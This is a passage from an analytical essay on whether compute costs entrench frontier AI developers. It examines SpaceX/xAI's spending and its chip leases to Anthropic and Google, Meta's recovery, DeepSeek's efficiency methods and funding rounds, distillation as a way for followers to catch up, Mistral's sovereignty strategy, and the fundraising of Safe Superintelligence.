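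The segment includes X, so these are not the costs of Grok alone. X's advertising revenue reduces the loss, but its staff and server costs add to it.

The segment used roughly $14 billion in cash in 2025. This estimate adds its capital spending to its $1.24 billion loss that year, as measured by SpaceX before depreciation and some other costs. Adding the operating loss instead would be a mistake because it includes depreciation, which spreads the cost of chips bought earlier over several years.

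The same calculation gives $8.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, about as much as a minimal challenger that rented its compute would need for the whole year. SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion that quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

AI capital spending then doubled. It reached $15.8 billion in the second quarter, according to ICT Business' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe*, and $16.4 billion in the third, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Spending over the nine months was about $40 billion, more than three times the figure for all of 2025.

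| SpaceX's AI segment, including X | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

### Renting to the leaders

Revenue grew so quickly mainly because SpaceX began renting chips to its competitors. Anthropic's lease, signed in May 2026 for $1.25 billion a month, runs until May 2029 and covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips across the two Colossus sites. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) reports that Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 until June 2029. At full price, the two leases bring in $26 billion a year. So two leaders are renting compute that an entrant built, and one of them,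 Google, already owned more AI compute than any other company.

Anthropic's rent was about half of the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, including $2.37 billion from the segment that runs Starlink, its satellite internet service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That leaves about $420 million for rockets and AI together. The rocket business had lost $662 million in the first quarter, so unless it had improved a great deal, the AI segment made a profit.

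In *The Warring States Period*, Zhang writes that there were spare chips to lease because earlier versions of Grok were no longer competitive. SpaceX told investors that it still had enough compute for its own models and could take back the leased capacity if needed.

The price alone may explain why SpaceX rented out the chips. A commenter on Zhang's essay calculated that Google is paying about $48 billion a year per gigawatt, four times the normal rate on a five-year contract. Even a developer with a very successful model might rent out some chips at that price. But Anthropic and Google presumably expected the chips to be worth at least that much to them, and SpaceX preferred the rent to what it could have earned by using them for Grok.

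Anthropic's rent would probably take more than nine months to repay SpaceX's investment. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built the first Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the usual cost, and concludes that the rent would repay the investment in under a month. But the $2.7 million can hardly include the chips. At Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt, which does include them, the roughly 300 megawatts at the first site would cost $11.4 billion, or about nine months' rent. The rent also covers chips at the second site, so the full payback would probably take longer.

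The arrangement fits the argument from complementary assets quite well, because SpaceX can profit from scarce compute even when a tenant has the better model. But this income is less secure than the headline figures suggest. The two leases would bring in over $70 billion if both ran to the end. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the contracted sales from all the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter at only $14.1 billion, probably because Anthropic can leave at 90 days' notice.

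### Grok since the merger

SpaceX also spent heavily on things other than compute. In April 2026, it obtained an option to buy Cursor, the coding-tool company, for $60 billion in shares, nearly five times SpaceX's AI capital spending in 2025. SpaceX told investors that programmers' requests, revisions and design decisions would help it train Grok. It used Cursor's data for Grok 4.5, which came out in July.

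Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the improvement to a longer supplementary training run, better data and a wide range of reinforcement-learning tasks. The company had Grok 4.5 generate new worked examples and then filtered out the bad ones. In the company's own comparison, Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a composite of nine tests and was one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it was well behind both on Terminal-Bench.

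In the summer of 2026, xAI was again close to the best public models, and it released Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The next model took longer. On November 10, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished its initial training and entered reinforcement learning (EconoTimes, 2026, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*). It was delayed partly because engineers had rewritten the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, work that more chips would not necessarily have sped up.

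When asked how Grok 4.8 compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). Grok 4.8 was unfinished at the time, but Musk had little reason to undersell it. He predicted that Grok 5, which SpaceX was already training at Colossus II in June, would surpass Opus 5.5. Grok 4.8 was still not generally available on December 6, and a rumoured release date of December 9 was based on one person's interpretation of a teaser image.

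Anthropic, whose model Musk was praising, was by then SpaceX's largest known compute customer. The leases help pay for future versions of Grok, but they also give Anthropic compute that helps it stay ahead of Grok.

### Meta's return

Meta started with plenty of compute and fell behind anyway. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI was renting. Its Llama models were strong at first, but other developers' private models soon overtook them.

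Only part of that compute was available for Llama. According to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI, Meta was using about half of it for its main business in mid-2025, largely to choose which posts and advertisements people see. The other half would still have been roughly as much as Anthropic had at the end of that year, and Anthropic was competing for the lead. So a shortage of chips probably doesn't explain Meta's problems.

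Meta's most visible response was to offer top researchers enormous pay packages. In June 2025, it paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that produces training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead the new laboratory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also promised the researchers more compute, and Meta signed large contracts to rent it from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

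About a year after the hiring began, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Zhang judged it competitive for its price but not at the leading edge. He also wrote that morale at Meta was at a historic low and that the company was "drafting" employees to produce data for its training runs. Meta's spending had made it a serious competitor again, but in mid-2026 Zhang thought it had not yet put the company in the lead.

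We cannot tell how much of the recovery came from the new researchers and how much from the additional compute. The same problem arises with xAI, which added chips and Cursor's data at about the same time. The two declines are more informative. Meta fell behind despite having a very large fleet of chips, and xAI lost its lead soon after the largest known training run, so compute was not enough in either case.

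### What another newcomer could copy

xAI did show that a newcomer can obtain compute quickly. It built Colossus and trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 before SpaceX owned it, mostly with money from investors. That favours the view that the frontier is open to very large capital over the view that compute shuts newcomers out altogether. But the $12 billion that xAI raised in 2024 was about nine times as much as Inflection's large round the year before, and few founders could have persuaded investors to provide it.

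Musk's other companies supplied much more than money. Tesla gave up its place in the queue for chips and is working with SpaceX on a chip factory. X gives Grok an audience and access to about 350 million posts a day. Since the merger, SpaceX has paid for Cursor with its shares. Starlink provides a steady profit, although its operating income of $4.4 billion in 2025 was only about a third of that year's AI capital spending. Musk also holds over 80 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, so other shareholders cannot force him to stop spending, whereas a typical start-up founder has to persuade investors again at each funding round.

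A weaker model is also less dangerous for SpaceX than for an ordinary start-up, because SpaceX can rent its chips to someone else if Grok fails to attract customers. A newcomer that rents its own compute does not have this source of income. Even a newcomer that built a data centre could not count on the rental prices of 2026, which Zhang doubts will last.

Even SpaceX will need far more money to keep up. It plans to have up to 10 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), compared with 1.4 in mid-2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, adding 8.6 gigawatts would cost about $327 billion. Building as cheaply as SpaceX did at Colossus II might save a fifth of that, but the rest would still be more than twice the $100 billion in cash and securities the company held in August. Gerut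 reports that analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

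## Whether efficiency can replace compute: DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Few newcomers could borrow on SpaceX's scale, so it matters whether better methods can make up for having less compute. DeepSeek is the usual example. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it took no outside investment until 2026. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. Both became famous largely because they seemed to have cost so little.

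### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China because of American export controls. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same price and puts the extra cost of R1 at $294,000.

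| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a trial version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The figures are believable for what they cover. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips would take about 54 days to complete the main training stage. But DeepSeek says the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 figure leaves out experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips. Neither includes salaries.

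They also leave out the price of the hardware. An H100 reportedly cost about $30,000 in 2024, and at that price V3's cluster would have cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, some of them less powerful than the H800. If that is right, the V3 run used about 4 per cent of those chips.

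So $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to repeat the run for someone who already knew exactly what to do.

### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek saved compute mainly by using only a small part of the model at a time. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the layers contain a large number of small networks called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and uses the few that score highest, along with some that it always uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 18 times as much compute to train on the same text, but would probably be somewhat better.

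This design can waste chips if the model keeps choosing the same experts, because the chips that hold the others are then mostly idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the experts' scores during training, lowering those of overused experts and raising those of underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the model picks, not how much weight it gives their outputs.

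Another method saves memory. To produce each new token, a language model uses information it has stored about all the earlier ones. For a long text, this store becomes very large. V3 keeps a compressed version and reconstructs the details as needed. This mainly helps when the model is running, because each chip can serve more users or handle longer texts. It also helps with reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate a lot of text.

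DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An H100-class chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and the numbers take up half the memory. But an 8-bit number can have only 256 values, so rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. To limit these errors, DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. It says it was the first to show that this approach works for an extremely large model. It also arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data, which made the H800's slow connections less of a problem.

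Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3's main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, around a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek's chips also did about three times as many operations per second as the older ones OpenAI used. Together, these differences explain why V3 needed about a twentieth as many chip-hours as GPT-4.

The saving is large, but not far from what one would expect. If compute efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a developer should need about a seventh of GPT-4's compute to match it 21 months later, when V3 came out. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably beat that trend, but by far less than the comparison between $5.6 million and $100 million suggests.

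### V4 and the search for more chips

DeepSeek used the same approach on a larger scale for V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or three times as much as V3's. That is less than half of GPT-4's total and about a fiftieth of Grok 4's. At V3's speed and price, the run would have cost about $16 million.

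V4's main advance was in handling long texts. It merges its stored information about neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. Some layers use only the most relevant entries, while others merge them much further and use them all. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 needs 27 per cent of the compute that its predecessor, V3.2, needs for each new token, and 10 per cent of the memory for stored information. DeepSeek judged that V4 trailed the best models in reasoning by about three to six months.

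DeepSeek still wants more chips despite its better methods. Shan and Patel write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that it "cannot buy the compute it needs" and is working with the Chinese company Huawei to make up the difference. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026, DeepSeek was running a small model, V4.1 Flash, for its users on Huawei's Ascend chips.

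Training on Chinese chips is harder. The Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend chips for V4's post-training, the further training that follows the main run (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips in 2027, which would extend a partnership that has so far been about inference (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

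DeepSeek has also started to raise money like its rivals. Its first outside funding round, in June 2026, brought in over $7 billion. Liang supplied a controlling share, and the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). A second round followed within months. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites earlier reports that this round raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion), and puts DeepSeek's value afterwards at $91.7 billion.

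Most of the new money seems to be for compute. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) says computing power is the main priority of the second round and mentions a large data centre that DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia. According to 凤凰网's *估值4814亿！曝DeepSeek启动第二轮融资，V4正式版要来了* (2026), the company has been recruiting people to plan and run a gigawatt-scale site and is reportedly designing its own inference chip.

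The two rounds total about $23 billion. That would fund the minimal challenger estimated earlier for more than two and a half years, but it would cover about seven months of compute at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. DeepSeek, which did the most to popularise the idea that efficiency can replace compute, is now trying to get much more compute.

### What other Chinese developers spend

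DeepSeek does not publish accounts, but the listing documents of Z.ai and MiniMax give a better idea of what it costs to follow the leaders.

China Innovation Watch reports that Z.ai spent 1.595 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025. About 70 per cent of that, or 1.145 billion yuan ($160 million), went on compute. Revenue was 191 million yuan, so research and development cost more than eight times what the company took in.

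Z.ai spent $160 million on research compute in six months, nearly 30 times V3's widely cited $5.6 million. If the share that Denain and Wu calculated for Z.ai's final training runs applied to that period, only about $20 million went to those runs.

MiniMax owns no training clusters. According to ChinaTalk, its prospectus calls this a "light-asset" strategy. The strategy leaves the company exposed to increases in the price of renting compute, like those of 2026. ChinaTalk also reports that more than 212 million people used MiniMax's products in the first nine months of 2025. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 23.3 per cent in that period and fell to 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026.

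Moonshot's K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Raschka's index. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) lists K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, among the Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and adds that none of their developers has advertised training them on Chinese chips. K3's size is a poor guide to its cost, because training compute depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how much text it learns from. Moonshot is good evidence of how well a Chinese newcomer can do, but without those figures or accounts like Z.ai's, it is weak evidence of how cheaply a newcomer can do it.

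### Can a developer manage with a tenth of the compute?

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Ho considers three ways a developer could make up for having less compute: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders. If a leader has ten times as much compute and both developers learn to get three times as much out of what they have, the leader's advantage is still tenfold.

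A developer with little compute may be inventive because it has a strong incentive to save. It can also take more risks because it loses less when a run fails. DeepSeek's memory compression is a good example of such invention. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea works on a large scale, and some ideas, such as the transformer, are more valuable at that scale.

The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google developed most of the important innovations, including reasoning models, and doubts that poorer developers will innovate faster.

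Developers can copy a leading system quickly. In 2021, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, knowing only the broad outline of its design. Their system scored 80 on the main measure of accuracy, against 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute. Ho also estimates that R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 within months, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

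But the leaders also benefit from DeepSeek's ideas, since they can read its papers and hire its researchers. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed the need for research. Ho therefore doubts that copying comes close to offsetting a tenfold gap.

### Learning from a stronger model

That leaves distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

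Distillation can work very well. DeepSeek trained several smaller models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The table gives the percentage each model got right on AIME (a mathematics competition for school students), MATH (a wider range of competition problems) and GPQA (PhD-level science questions). The GPT-4o results are for the May 2024 version and come from DeepSeek's own tests.

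| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

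The 7-billion-parameter model did far better than GPT-4o on AIME but slightly worse on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. The two smallest models started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so distillation from R1 explains only part of their results. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH.

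A developer that wants a good all-round model should expect to gain less from distillation. Ho's other evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one of the methods used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in training text. Ho also cites GPT-5 mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. People comparing the two preferred GPT-5's answers only about 56 per cent of the time, but the smaller model falls further behind on some tests.

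Distillation requires a modest amount of text. R1's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Ho estimates at perhaps 100 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, that would cost $2 million. Access to a leader's model is therefore worth much more to a rival than to an ordinary customer.

Ho concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Small models cannot learn everything a large one can do, and distilled models may do better on tests than in ordinary use. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to make a model that reasons well in many settings. Ho thinks developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot fully compete at the frontier, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that.

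The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, as Ho admits. His examples are hard to compare because Olmo 3 used less text and the mini models used fewer parameters, and neither saving converts easily into compute. He also considers the three approaches mostly one at a time, although their savings could multiply. If each gave a poorer developer only a 2.2-fold advantage, together they would make up for a tenfold gap. Ho gives good reasons, but no measurements, for thinking that invention and copying offer much less than that.

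Ho also seems to be mistaken about the R1 experiment when he says in a note that the smaller models learned from R1's full probabilities for each possible next token, which an outsider usually cannot see. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained them on finished examples, which makes the experiment more relevant to a newcomer than Ho suggests. However, DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, whereas OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from customers.

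The gap has also changed since Ho wrote. DeepSeek has raised most of its money since then, which should help. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year, about six times what it spent in 2025. A developer that had a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025 and kept the same budget would now have less than a fiftieth.

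### Why leaders gain from efficiency too

Ho's test is whether a method helps the poorer developer more. This is similar to Pilz and colleagues' argument about the access effect and the performance effect, which they illustrate with an example where a large developer, a smaller company and an individual reach the same new capability one after another.

Suppose these three start with 100, 10 and 1 units of compute, their budgets stay the same, and better methods and chips make each unit three times as useful every year. Suppose also that the capability requires the equivalent of 200 original units.

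| Year | Large developer | Smaller company | Individual | Who has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 | Nobody |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 | Large developer |
| 3 | 2,700 | 270 | 27 | Smaller company as well |
| 5 | 24,300 | 2,430 | 243 | All three |

The smaller company gets the capability two years after the large developer, which is the access effect. By then the large developer has 13 times as much compute as the capability requires and may have found other capabilities that the smaller company lacks, which is the performance effect. The large developer still has ten times as much compute as the smaller company.

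The gap grows if the large developer also spends more. If its budget doubled every year while the smaller company's stayed the same, it would have the equivalent of 21,600 units after three years, or 80 times as much as the smaller company.

The two effects also suggest how far behind a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be. If both developers' compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency improves 3-fold, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The follower would then be about ten months behind, or about seven months if efficiency improved 10-fold a year. A follower that does better than this must either use its compute more efficiently than the leader or look better on tests than it really is.

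All of this assumes that everyone has the same methods. Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to keep more of their methods secret, and noted that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek has published its main methods, so leaders can use them, but DeepSeek often has to work out the leaders' methods for itself.

Distillation is the main exception to the argument. Unlike most other improvements, it can narrow the gap, because a follower can learn a lot from a stronger model's outputs while the leader has little to gain from a weaker model's.

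### Whether a dependent follower counts

If Moonshot and other followers owe much of their success to Claude, it is unclear whether they count as evidence against entrenchment.

Followers' cheap models do limit what leaders can charge, because a customer who needs help with routine code has little reason to care how a model learned to write it. Goldstein and Salib's argument also doesn't depend on whether followers catch up by research or by distillation.

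Such followers are much weaker evidence that a newcomer could take the lead. Nobody can distil a model that does not exist yet, so a developer that relied entirely on distillation would always be behind. It would also depend on access to its rivals' models. Ho notes that leaders could keep their best models to themselves or sell access only to customers they trust. That dependence is close to entrenchment, except that leaders have not found it easy to restrict access. If MiniMax did collect 10 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic failed to stop it in time.

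Counting followers could also overstate how independent they are. If several Chinese developers learned from Claude, they would compete with one another on price, but one decision by Anthropic could set them all back.

DeepSeek, however, probably did more than copy. It trained R1-Zero to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, which does not require imitating a stronger model. For V4, it trained its own separate models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then distilled them all into a single model.

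A developer that saves money by learning from others can spend more on its own research, and may get ahead if it finds something the leaders have missed. The best test of whether followers can manage on their own would be for the leaders to cut off access to their strongest models. If followers still kept up, that would be strong evidence that they can. If they fell steadily further behind, their earlier success would be weak evidence that they could challenge the leaders.

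## How many entrants succeeded: Mistral, the funded start-ups and those that left

xAI and DeepSeek get most of the attention because both caught up with the leaders, at least for a time. But their success says little about the barrier to entry unless one also counts the companies that tried and failed. If six newcomers try and five catch up, the barrier is low. If a hundred try and five catch up, it is high, although the list of successes is the same.

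This selection problem is hard to avoid because failed developers are hard to find. Some run out of money before outsiders have heard of them. Others keep their name and website but stop training large models, so lists of AI companies still include them.

Even a complete list of attempts would not show whether compute entrenches the leaders, because founders who expect to fail seldom start. If the barrier were so high that only Elon Musk could cross it, the success rate might be 100 per cent, because nobody else would try. The rate can also fall while the barrier stays the same, if investors become more willing to back companies that will probably fail. So what each company had to spend matters as much as whether it succeeded.

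### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Within about two months, they raised €105 million in seed funding, before they had a product. In September 2025, the company raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led the round. A year later, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, as Stanciuc recounts in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). Samsung led that round, and its co-leaders included a fund that the European Commission had set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

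The seed round would have covered about three months of the minimal challenger's budget in 2023, and the latest round would cover about five months in 2026. Mistral's fundraising has therefore grown slightly faster than the cost of entry, but the company has never had enough for a full year at the frontier. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) puts the total Mistral had raised by July 2026 at about €3.7 billion. Adding September's €3 billion gives roughly $7.7 billion at $1.15 to the euro, which is less than the challenger would spend in 2026.

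Mistral has managed with very little compute. Its largest model, Mistral Large 4, has 1 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Its head of science, Pierre Stock, described the cluster as a 10-megawatt site in France (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 million per megawatt, a site of that size would cost about $380 million.

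*Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) describes each of the 3,800 units as a pair of graphics chips, which would double the total. Mistral's own count of 3,800 chips fits the power supply better. Nvidia puts 72 of these chips in a rack that draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 3,800 chips need about 7 megawatts before cooling, and 7,600 would need about 14.

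Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to 9,500 H100s. xAI's first cluster, two years earlier, had more than ten times as many. Mistral did not disclose how long the training took, but three months at a third of the chips' peak 16-bit speed would total about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's total and a twentieth of Grok 4's.

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and the model's weights on October 29, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, but in the company's own figures it is effectively tied with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on one of the main coding indexes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were still well ahead. Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral says the final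 version uses 47 per cent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which should lower the cost.

Mensch is more ambitious than these results suggest. Two days after the preview came out, he said on French radio that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). The company plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and raise more money, Constantin reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026). But if the leaders' training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a sixfold increase will barely narrow the gap.

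### Control as a selling point

Mistral's main argument to customers is that its models let them keep control of the AI they use. The company says in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its announcement of the September round, that organisations used to ask who could build the most powerful model and now ask how to use AI without giving up control of it. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government decides.

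That argument became much stronger in June 2026, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend access to its two best models for nearly three weeks. Stock told Fortune that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare now ask above all for assurance that they won't lose access.

Critics doubt that this makes Mistral a contender. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, wrote in August that Mistral's models could not compete with the best American ones, or even with some Chinese ones, and that the company still partly depended on American chips and cloud services. Le Monde Informatique, in *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, considers Mistral clearly behind in large language models but thinks it may find a different market. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, reports that Max Junestrand,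 head of the Swedish legal-software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic and would rather build applications on models bought from others. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also argues that Europe can gain more from using frontier AI than from building it.

Mistral's competitors can also offer customers control over a model. 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026) describes a customer that replaced Mistral's models with three families of Chinese open-weight models, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers. The customer's costs fell by half. Stock counters that Chinese models might secretly leak a company's data, or that China might restrict their export. The second risk seems smaller for models that customers have already downloaded.

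Mistral has stayed in business as a follower for more than three years, which is some evidence that the market has room for companies with far less compute than the leaders. But some of its customers and investors want a European supplier for its own sake, although that motive should be weaker outside Europe, where Mistral earns about 40 per cent of its revenue. A start-up with the same models but no government eager for it to exist might have found it harder to raise money.

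### Selling compute

Mistral has also started selling computing capacity. In August 2026, its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* set out a plan to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, a hundred times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4. Epoch AI's estimate implies that a gigawatt would cost $38 billion, considerably more than the company is worth.

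To help finance this, Mistral sells what it calls European Compute Units. Customers commit to several years of spending and receive computing capacity once Mistral has built it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that the commitments last around five years and that customers cannot leave early. Such contracts should reassure lenders. Customers bear the risk that the data centres are finished late.

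The five anchor customers are ASML, the travel-software company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. As Stanciuc points out, ASML is also a major investor in Mistral, and an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected customer. The same could be said of an order from the French state.

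Mistral's platform also began to offer other companies' models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*, sees this as a move from only making models towards supplying infrastructure. Hosting GLM fits awkwardly with Stock's warnings about Chinese models, but it makes commercial sense because Mistral can still be paid for running a Chinese model if a customer decides it is better value.

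SpaceX similarly makes money by renting chips to Anthropic, but it had already built its data centres, while almost none of Mistral's planned gigawatt of capacity exists. If the plan works, Mistral could do well even if its models fall further behind, so its revenue and valuation will become weaker evidence of whether it has overcome the barrier to building frontier models.

### Start-ups funded before they had a product

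Mistral released its first model about five months after its founding. Several later start-ups have raised much more money and taken much longer.

Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case. Sutskever and his co-founders said in 2024 that its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence. In 2025, the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion with no product, revenue or published research, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). It relied mainly on Google's TPU chips until Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026. According to 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026), Nvidia invested $5 billion, and the deal includes large-scale access to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. Dina reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) that the company expects ten times as much compute within 12 months.

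Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI has raised $7 billion in total. That would fund the minimal challenger for about ten months. In August, an investor said on a podcast that SSI would release its first model that month, but the company still has no known model.

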